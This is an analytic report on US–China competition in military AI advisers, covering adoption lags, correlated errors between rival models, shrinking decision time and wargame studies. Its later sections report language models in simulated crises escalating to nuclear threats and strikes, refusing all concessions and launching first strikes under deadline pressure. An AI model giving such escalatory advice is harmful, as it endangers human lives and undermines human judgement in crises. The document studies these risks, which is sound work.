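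Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security similarly describes the contest between the United States and China as an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. Scharre's 2021 paper, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race because spending on it was too low. One estimate put AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, or 0.7% of the US defence budget.

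In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the US military was "charitably five years behind" the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten. Scharre said that a model lead of six to 12 months would then mean nothing, and that it was unclear which country was better at adoption. On this view, finding the best way to use a technology is usually what matters most in a military revolution. For example, Britain built the first flat-deck aircraft carrier, but by 1941 the Japanese and American navies had developed carrier warfare further.

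Scharre's five-year figure is probably too pessimistic for AI advisers now. It covered military AI in general, and it predates both the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models and US planners' use of AI tools in the war on Iran. The central point still holds, because a headquarters may receive a new model within 30 days without having worked out how to use it.

### Secret and operational data

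The operational data that Hegseth counts on could extend a lead for years, because a rival cannot copy the data from a public service and China has not fought a major war since 1979. Every operation that uses AI advisers also produces a record of what they recommended and what happened next, which developers can use to improve the advisers.

A large store of secret data can also mislead. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre described VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system meant to predict a surprise American attack from indicators such as blood bank stocks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. The KGB judged its agents on whether they brought in information, so they sent in reports whether or not these meant anything, and the system ran on bad data. Scharre adds that without real surprise attacks to learn from, there is also no good way to test such a system. The data lead is therefore probably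 large for targeting and logistics, and much smaller for advice in a nuclear crisis.

### Evidence from the two forces

American use is easier to follow because the Pentagon announces much of it. One of the more useful summaries is 中国军网's *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI reshapes the command support system of modern warfare"), an October 2026 survey of foreign command systems that two authors at China's National Defence University wrote for the Chinese military's newspaper. It describes GenAI.mil, which gives US personnel AI tools for analysing intelligence, interpreting images and drafting documents on networks with different levels of secrecy. It also reports that the US military has connected Maven, its command platform, to a tool that analyses public sources by itself. At Nellis Air Force Base, the US Air Force has tested whether AI can process battlefield data and suggest actions under realistic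 conditions.

The two authors say that several armies are moving towards using AI to help work through plans while people make the final decision. Their examples include Ukraine's Marichka, which compares forces, estimates losses and draws up several courses of action for brigade staffs. They also warn that as algorithms supply more of the assessments, their speed will make misjudgements more harmful, and they want human review and traceable responsibility. The article covers foreign armies, not China's own systems, but it shows that Chinese officers follow American practice closely. That should help them avoid some American mistakes, though they would learn much more from planning with an AI adviser than from reading about one.

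Procurement records give more direct evidence about China. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a CSET study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, found that the Chinese military bought from many newer private companies as well as from state-owned arms manufacturers, which suggests that it can obtain commercial technology. Contracts don't show whether officers use what the military orders.

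US Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, said in December 2026 that over the past year China had added AI to the networks linking its sensors to missiles "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Rounds sees classified intelligence but offered no figures in public, and a network that finds ships for missiles to hit differs from an adviser that interprets a rival's intentions. His remark is still a reason to doubt that China is many years behind in connecting AI to military data.

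### Buying time with early access

Elbaum proposed in June 2026 that the Pentagon protect its lead by getting new models before anyone else. The Pentagon would station liaisons inside the leading AI companies to learn what their next models could do. When a liaison saw a breakthrough, the Pentagon and the company would arrange for the armed forces to have exclusive access for a time before the public launch. The Pentagon would also build a fast process for refining the models with fresh data from the field, running automated safety checks and putting the results into working tools.

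The proposal would lengthen the model lag. If US forces receive a model three months before its public release and China matches it five months after, the lag becomes eight months. Distillation would also start later, because outsiders could not collect the model's answers during those first three months. But the forces would gain little if they needed a year to put the model to use. Elbaum acknowledges that access to a leading model is necessary but not sufficient for an operational edge, and the refinement process is meant to supply the rest.

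Exclusive access would be hard to sustain in a competitive market. In March 2026, four American companies were within 25 points of one another on Arena, according to Stanford HAI. A company that held back its best model for three months could lose customers to the others, and Chinese developers could distil a competitor's model in the meantime. The plan would therefore need several companies to take part and accept the cost each time they held back a model.

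It could also weaken testing, because users find many of a model's faults after its public release, and under this plan commanders would have the model before then. Haste has weakened military testing before. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* recounts that the V-22 Osprey programme, under schedule pressure, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition in its tilting-rotor aircraft. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

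### A range for each lag

The ranges below are for the American lead over China in late 2026. Measurements support the range for models, but the other two are judgements based on little evidence.

| Lag | Rough range | Evidence for a longer American lead | Evidence for a shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 to 10 months | Longer intervals between Chinese releases; a wider gap on private tests | Successful distillation of Gemini or its successors; Chinese models level on private tests |
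| Integration | 0 to 2 years | Repeated failures in Chinese trials with secret data | Chinese headquarters planning exercises with models on secret networks |
| Use | From 3 years behind to 3 years ahead | US staffs with advisers clearly beating staffs without them in realistic exercises | US commanders ignoring their advisers or trusting them blindly |

The low end of the model range comes from Raschka and the high end from the private benchmarks. For integration, the United States has the more visible record of putting AI tools on secret networks, but Rounds's remark makes a lead of much more than two years hard to believe. The use range starts from Scharre's estimate that the US military was five to ten years behind the frontier. If one army were five years behind and the other ten, the gap between them would be five years, and integration could account for two of those. Scharre could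 not tell which country was better at adoption, so the remaining three years could favour either.

Adding the midpoints gives an American lead of about a year and a half. Adding the extremes gives a range from a Chinese lead of nearly three years to an American lead of nearly six. Scharre told Rodriguez that neither government can be sure because a state can count its rival's aircraft and tanks but has no comparable way to tell whose algorithms are better.

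The lead is probably shorter for advice to national leaders than for advice to whole armies. A leader's office has few users and could connect an open-weight model to its own files in months, whereas an army has to train thousands of officers and link many separate networks. The lead should also shrink with time, because much of the integration work happens only once. A staff that has connected one model to its data can replace it with a better one fairly quickly. Once both sides have done that work, the remaining lead will be the few months by which one side's models trail the other's, lengthened or shortened by any difference in how well their commanders use them.

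## Estimating the errors that rival advisers share

When both states use AI advisers, the harm from shared errors depends on how often the advisers are wrong together, what they are wrong about, and whether anyone acts on their advice.

### Three American models on 568 questions

The clearest measurement comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026), which put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability that the answer would be Yes. Spiro then subtracted the known outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No) from each forecast to get its error, so a 70% forecast for an event that never happened had an error of +0.7.

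The errors of different companies' models were strongly correlated. The correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. A correlation of 0 would mean that two models' errors do not rise and fall together, and 1 would mean that they do so perfectly. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the mean barely changed, to 0.78, when Spiro left out the questions that all three got right with near certainty. Spiro concludes that consulting all three models adds little to consulting one.

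It is harder to say whether the models are more alike than people are. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. This way of measuring errors also makes weak forecasters look alike. Suppose half the answers are Yes, and two people each toss a coin to choose between forecasting 30% and 70%. Their forecasts are uncorrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86 because both are measured against the same outcomes.

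The three models did much better than always answering 50%, which would give a mean squared error of 0.25. Their errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, and the Metaculus crowd's was 0.08. Still, part of the 0.77 must come from the events being hard to foresee, and the rest from the models reasoning alike.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards both the models' forecasts and the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, Spiro detected no influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so a modest influence remains possible. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and probably less inclined than most people to copy a chatbot.

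The models may have learned some of their errors from people. All three gave Yes too high a probability on average. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd also overestimated Yes on geopolitical questions, by 0.068 compared with the models' 0.074. Across five subjects, the crowd's bias and the models' bias had a correlation of 0.87, although five subjects are too few to prove much. If the models did learn these errors from people, two rival governments without AI might already share some of them.

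### Pairing American models with Chinese ones

Spiro tested only American models, and old ones by the standards of late 2026. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered many more models, using exam-style questions from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, which had 71 models and four possible answers to each question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

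The Helm models came from 15 companies, including China's DeepSeek and Qwen. Kim and colleagues did not report American–Chinese pairs separately, but they found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. The errors of rival advisers may therefore become more alike as both advisers improve.

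Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, report how closely the errors of American and Chinese models are correlated on real events. They gave four American models (Claude) and two Chinese models (Qwen) questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On questions settled after June 2025, the squared errors of Claude and Qwen models had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.75 between Claude models. On questions settled before 2025, the correlations were lower, at 0.32 between Claude and Qwen models and 0.53 between Claude models. The Claude models may have remembered some of those earlier outcomes, whereas Qwen's training data ended in October 2023. The later questions are the better guide to a crisis, because a crisis would be new to both sides' advisers.

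The Qwen models were small and dated from 2024, so newer Chinese models could be closer to American ones. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 113 Metaculus questions. The forecasts of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were close to those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, while those of Grok 4, an American model, differed more. The researchers, who work for a forecasting company, compared forecasts rather than errors. They also gave every model background research on each question, which may have made the forecasts more similar.

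Chinese and American models also write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' answers to open-ended questions and found DeepSeek-V3's almost as similar to GPT-4o's (0.81) as to those of Qwen-Max, another Chinese model (0.82). Models that write alike may still make different mistakes, though.

Leading models do not always make similar errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, while eight other models correlated with one another at about 0.90. But Claude and Gemini were one of Spiro's highly correlated pairs, so the result depends heavily on the task and the measure.

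For an American and a Chinese adviser, 0.5 is a reasonable working figure, though the true value could be much higher or lower. Distillation would raise it, because a student model can learn its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. The researchers gave every model the same question, but secret information would lower the figure because two governments would give their advisers different intelligence reports, written in different languages by people with different fears.

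### The choice of baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that findings like these depend on the baseline, because a researcher who says that models agree too much has to decide how much they would agree if they were independent. Monoculture is the usual name for many people relying on the same or very similar systems. The objection deserves some weight because Garg also worked on the leaderboard study.

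Shared errors are hard to estimate mainly because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two advisers never err on 80% of questions, and on the other 20% each errs half the time, independently of the other. Each is wrong on 10% of all questions, and both are wrong on 5%. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.44, even though the advisers have nothing in common except which questions they find hard.

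Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But the method can also hide real similarity. It estimates difficulty from the models' own failures, so if all the models share a blind spot, those questions are rated as hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only after other companies' models were added. For Helm, the researchers could not tell whether the agreement that disappeared reflected question difficulty or real similarity. On Hugging Face, they found clusters of models with related origins and concluded that some monoculture was real.

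To estimate how often both sides will be wrong at once, a government should count every joint error, including those on hard questions. If it wants to know how many joint errors a limit on AI advisers would prevent, it should compare the advisers with two human staffs working on the same problems, because a surprise attack that fools both models might have fooled both staffs as well. None of these studies compares AI advisers with the staffs of rival states, so they give much stronger support to the claim that shared errors would persist than to the claim that AI would add to them.

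### From correlation to joint error

If each adviser errs with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both err is

P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The probability that two advisers are both wrong is the probability if their errors were independent, plus an extra amount due to the correlation between their errors. If each adviser errs 10% of the time, independent advisers are both wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the probability rises to 0.01 + 0.77 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 7.9%.

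This calculation uses Spiro's figure only as an illustration. Spiro correlated the sizes of forecast errors, but the formula requires a correlation between right-or-wrong judgements, which could be higher or lower. The 10% error rate is invented.

| Correlation | Both err | Exactly one errs | Neither errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 81.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 85.5% |
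| 0.77 | 7.9% | 4.1% | 87.9% |

The table shows that if each adviser's error rate is fixed, a higher correlation between their errors makes it less likely that at least one adviser errs, a point that warnings about shared errors tend to leave out. Higher correlation replaces two cases where only one side is wrong with one where both are wrong and one where neither is. Correlation therefore does more harm than good only if a joint error is more than twice as bad as a lone one.

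That condition does not always hold. If one state's false alarm is enough to start a war, a second false alarm by the other adds little, and similar advisers would make war slightly less likely. But if a calm rival would normally notice the mistake and wait, or explain itself, a joint error could be many times worse, because neither side would be left to correct it.

### Why each side might adopt a shared adviser anyway

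States might also end up worse off through ordinary use of similar advisers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed how this can happen to two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

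The result depends on two conditions. The first is that a committee that has hired its top candidate and wants to hire a second does better, on average, by ranking the remaining candidates afresh than by taking the runner-up on its old list. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when its competitor's ranking was less accurate, because more good candidates are then left.

The proof takes a few steps:

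1. Suppose the competitor uses the algorithm. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the human evaluators, a firm would prefer its own evaluator, for the sake of the fresh opinion.
2. Make the algorithm more accurate until the firm is indifferent between the two. When both firms use the algorithm, each now does exactly as well as it would with its own evaluator against a competitor that uses the algorithm.
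3. A firm with its own evaluator would do better still if its competitor used an evaluator too, because the competition would be weaker. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm.
4. Make the algorithm very slightly more accurate again. Each firm now does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both remain worse off than they would be with their own evaluators.

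In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the loss. When no firm can gain by changing its own choice of adviser, the firms together still get at least half of the best achievable total, however many firms and advisers there are. (Jon Kleinberg worked on the 2021 paper.)

They compare the firms' actual hires with the hires under the best possible arrangement. If at least half the value of the best arrangement comes from people whom other firms have already hired, the actual total already includes that value. Otherwise, more than half comes from people who are still free when a firm's turn comes, and firms could obtain at least that much by switching advisers. Since no firm gains by switching, the actual total must be at least that large.

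The bound requires that no candidate be worth less than zero and that the advice be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, wherever they stand in the ranking. If advice can violate the second condition without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. If the violation is limited to a degree δ, the best total is at most 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times the actual one, so a δ of 0.5 guarantees only a fifth of the best total.

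The bound is of little use in a crisis. A firm's worst result is a worthless employee, while a war can leave both states far worse off than when they started. Scoring war as 0 and peace as 100 would avoid negative numbers, but a guarantee of half the best result would then allow a 50% chance of war. States in a crisis also react to each other's choices instead of picking from a common list, and a third party might deceive both advisers at once, which would break the condition about correct ordering. The warning from hiring still applies, though, that a more accurate adviser can be worth adopting for each state and still leave the two of them worse off.

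### Shared beliefs and shared suspicion

Some shared errors make war less likely. In Fearon's $100 dispute, where war costs each side $20, suppose each state has a 50% chance of winning, but both advisers put state A's chance at 70%. A will accept no less than $50 and B no less than $10, so any split that gives A between $50 and $90 is acceptable to both. B may give up as much as $20 more than it would with accurate advice, but the states avoid war. If the advisers had instead made different mistakes, each giving its own government a 75% chance, no settlement could have satisfied both.

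The advisers' agreement about the same fact matters here, and advisers that share a habit may still disagree. Two models that both flatter their users could each predict victory for its own government. Their developers might describe this as the same fault, but it would produce the conflicting estimates that make a settlement impossible.

A shared tendency to overestimate hostility is even more dangerous, because each side's preparations prompt more from the other. Suppose each state responds to a threat with military preparations 80% as large as the threat it perceives. Neither intends to attack, and with accurate advisers neither would prepare at all. If only A's adviser overestimates the other side's preparations by one unit, A's preparations settle at about 2.2 units and B's at 1.8. If both advisers do, both sides settle at 4. If each state responded in full to the threat it perceived,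 the preparations would never stop growing.

In this example, two suspicious advisers lead to twice the total preparations that one does. By the test for joint errors, similarity between the advisers does harm if these extra preparations more than double the danger of war. That seems likely if war becomes a serious risk only when preparations pass some level, such as when one side has enough forces at the border to attack without warning.

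The forecasting studies mostly measure shared beliefs about facts. Every model was asked the same question without being assigned a side, so the studies could not show how two advisers would judge each other's governments. The models' lean towards answering Yes is not a sign of suspicion either, since Yes can mean a ceasefire as easily as an invasion. Simulated crises, in which models act for opposing states, are better evidence of whether advisers tend to suspect the rival government. Shared beliefs about facts can also do harm. If both advisers wrongly think that whoever strikes first will win, each government has a reason to attack before the other does.

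### Whether people follow the advice

A shared error does damage only if people act on it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, erodes commanders' judgement. They also argue that when similar systems are widely used, fewer people are able to notice what the systems miss. They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong.

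A direct test on future officers produced much lower figures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

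In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials.

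The cadets also considered how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that testing had been extensive and in 4.6% when told that it was still under way. The public made almost no distinction between the two. This suggests that training helps, although the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

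National leaders might follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did, because the cadets could check the easier pictures against a guide, while leaders have no similar way to check whether a rival is bluffing. Good advisers may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. But people can benefit from advice without accepting all of it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when the researchers instructed it to be overconfident.

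Uncertainty about how often officials follow wrong advice matters more than uncertainty about how correlated the advisers' errors are. If officials in each state follow wrong advice with probability f, independently of each other, both states act on a joint error with probability f² × P(both err). With a joint error rate of 7.9% and the cadets' f of 8.3%, this happens in about 0.05% of judgements, or one in 1,800. If f is 70%, in the middle of the range that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite, it happens in 3.9%, or one in 26. The second figure is about 70 times the first, whereas moving from independent advisers to a correlation of 0.77 raises the probability only eightfold. These two figures would be closer together if an error that persuaded one government also tended to persuade the other.

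A state can lower its own f whatever its rival does. If one government cut its f from 70% to 8.3% while the other stayed at 70%, the chance that both act on a joint error would fall from 3.9% to about 0.5%. The first government would keep its adviser, and would lose decision advantage only if its officials also began to reject good advice or took too long to check it.

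## Working out the decision time left when both sides speed up

Officials can catch an AI adviser's mistake only if they have time to look for it. Their own state's adviser can give them more time by shortening staff work, but a rival's adviser can reduce that time by letting the rival act sooner.

### A formula for deliberation time

Deliberation time is the difference between two quantities:

D = W − P

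W is the time from the first warning to when a response is due. P is the staff's processing time, which covers collecting reports, interpreting them and drawing up options. P also includes any time officials have to spend checking an AI adviser's output before passing it on.

Suppose state B is massing forces near state A. Without AI, A has 60 minutes from the first warning until it must respond, and its staff need 40 of them. An AI adviser cuts the staff's work to 15 minutes. If B has an adviser as well, its forces prepare faster and A gets only 30 minutes' warning. These numbers are invented.

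| Who has an adviser | A's warning (W) | A's staff work (P) | A's time to think (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Only A | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Both states | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Only B | 30 | 40 | −10 |

If only A adopts AI advisers, its decision time rises from 20 minutes to 45. Once B adopts them too, A's time falls to 15 minutes, five fewer than before either state adopted. The relative part of A's gain is therefore 45 − 15 = 30 minutes, and the joint part is 15 − 20 = −5 minutes.

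The joint part is negative because B's adviser shortens A's warning by 30 minutes, while A's adviser saves only 25 minutes of staff work. If B's adviser had shortened it by 20 minutes, A would have had 25 minutes to think, and both states could have been better off with advisers than without. In either case, A would lose 25 minutes of decision time by giving up its adviser while B kept its own.

A figure of −10 means the response is due ten minutes before A's staff finish their analysis. A's leaders would have to act on incomplete analysis, hold back and accept the consequences, or decide in advance what to do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz describes an extreme case of deciding in advance, the Soviet Perimeter system. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would transfer launch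 authority to local commanders. Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Horowitz thinks fear of losing a fast conventional war could push governments towards similar arrangements, or towards launching their missiles on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. But nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat, so some of this pressure is not new.

### How much warning a rival's adviser removes

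CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese and American scholars have suggested that AI could speed up combat beyond human control, which Chinese writers call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". Both ideas involve autonomous weapons as well as advisers. An AI adviser can reduce the time a rival's staff spend planning, but it does not make trucks or ships move faster. Warning time before an invasion should therefore shrink much less than warning time before a cyberattack or a strike by missiles already in place.

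A government may also act as if it had less warning than it has. RAND says deterrence has to take into account, among other things, the perceived potential of a rival's AI, "whether they exist or not". If A's leaders wrongly believe that B can be ready in 30 minutes, they will try to respond within 30 minutes.

In some crises, B's adviser cannot shorten W. A ballistic missile takes the same time to arrive however quickly its owner planned the launch, and an ultimatum expires at a set hour. If W stays at 60 minutes, each state has 20 minutes to think when neither has an adviser and 45 when both do, so both gain 25 minutes. In practice, a missile attack leaves less than 60 minutes, because a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between continents, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby.

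Earlier detection of a launch would also help, because W starts at the first warning. Horowitz argues that this could give leaders time to reason more slowly and carefully. But they would have to trust the system, and Horowitz expects people to trust many new technologies less than they should for a time. During that time, leaders might ignore information that would have exposed a false alarm.

W also depends on how long leaders believe they can safely wait. Leaders who are sure their submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether a missile warning is real. Horowitz considers this confidence fundamental to AI's effect on nuclear stability, since states that have it gain less from taking risks to act faster. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may have less of this confidence and so be more tempted to automate.

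### Why leaders may not use the time they gain

Leaders who have 45 minutes to decide may still decide in ten if they fear what the rival will do in the meantime. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, studied this fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two rational players could become more likely to attack simply because each feared what the other feared.

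Lecture slides from Northwestern University introduce the idea with Schelling's example. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he fears the householder is about to, and the householder, knowing this, has a reason to shoot first.

A small calculation shows how such fear can use up the time that advisers save. Suppose an ultimatum leaves A's leader 45 minutes to think, and the leader believes that in each minute there is a probability h that B will strike. The probability that B strikes within t minutes is

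1 − (1 − h)^t

If h is 1%, waiting the full 45 minutes carries a 36% risk of being struck first. A leader who will accept no more than a 20% risk waits 22 minutes and then acts. Before either state had an adviser, the same leader would have used all 20 available minutes, at a risk of 18%.

Now suppose faster staff work makes the two sides more afraid of each other, because a rival that can plan a strike in 15 minutes gives less warning of one. If h rises to 2%, the leader waits only 11 minutes, little more than half as long as before, even though the advisers have more than doubled the time available.

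The calculation leaves out other things a leader could do, such as dispersing forces or telephoning the rival. These might help more than a faster adviser. If they brought h down to 0.5%, the leader could wait almost 45 minutes at the same 20% risk.

The unused minutes matter because a second look can reduce two opposite kinds of error. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling points out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more on the system can make both mistakes rarer, but on a fixed budget, guarding against one usually makes the other more likely. Time has a similar effect, so leaders who have no time to check have to choose which mistake they would rather risk.

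### Three models and a deadline

The best-known evidence on how language models behave when time is running out comes from a tournament that Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy, published in February 2026. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) summarises it. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

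On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, with no other deadline. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

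| Model | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour far more than the other models'. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's most extreme action in a game had a median score of 175, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, between the scores for threatening to destroy cities and for giving a final warning before doing so. Claude's median stayed near 850, the score for threatening cities, with or without a deadline.

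In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted a conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which became all-out nuclear war under a rule that sometimes made actions escalate by accident.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7% of choices.

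In one scenario close to Schelling's problem, Payne told each player that the other was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini launched an all-out nuclear war on turn 4, although it had up to 11 turns left, on the grounds that its chance to strike first was disappearing. In another game with the same scenario, Claude noted that the intelligence was of only moderate confidence, so it waited, began by pulling its forces back and eventually won.

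In the tournament, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude did not share a tendency to overestimate their opponents' aggression. On average, Gemini overestimated it by 55 points, GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43, and Claude was almost exactly right. Models from different companies may still be similar when they forecast ordinary events.

### What the deadline result can support

Payne's models played leaders rather than advising them, so the results show what such a model might recommend, not what a government would do. Payne told Axios that nobody is handing a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already shape human strategists' discussions.

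A limit on turns also differs from a shorter time to think. The models could reason as carefully on the last turn as on the first. Payne changed when the contest ended but did not change D for each decision. The deadline games are therefore more like an ultimatum that ends in final defeat than a warning that a leader has 15 minutes to answer.

The scenarios also differed. Games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne accepts that the effect of time therefore can't be completely isolated. The best evidence that deadlines had a separate effect is a contest over mineral deposits, which had a 15-turn deadline and mainly economic stakes. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games in that scenario, but as only one of the six sides it played in games without a deadline.

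The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action each turn gained territory. A model that was behind near the deadline could therefore win by using more force. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit. In a real crisis, a last-minute nuclear strike would be much less likely to count as winning. Payne also considers the 21 games too few for statistical confidence in all of the findings.

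In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21. Press accounts differ over which result they report as 95%. The headline from King's gives that figure for nuclear signalling (threats and preparations), while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives it for actual use.

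Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical nuclear weapon use at about 75%. That is probably an average for individual players, since Claude used these weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, although Live Science reports that no model did. The other two all-out wars, both involving GPT-5.2, resulted from the accident rule.

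Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 446* that the models used nuclear weapons earlier and more often than humans did in the same scenarios. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot support that comparison.

### Other models and other tests

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an earlier experiment, compared language models with 107 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed considerably when the researchers altered the scenario.

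Also in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. When a short extra instruction required the model to write down its thoughts about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. A general summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%.

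The experiment used one small model, with ten runs for each instruction, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a government's adviser. Still, the result suggests that a state could make its own adviser less aggressive with little delay, because the model needed to write fewer than 250 extra words per turn, which takes seconds.

The closest test of newer models as advisers is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026). It asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most polarised model. It recommended no escalation most often, 58% of the time, but also recommended nuclear use most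 often, at 1.9%.

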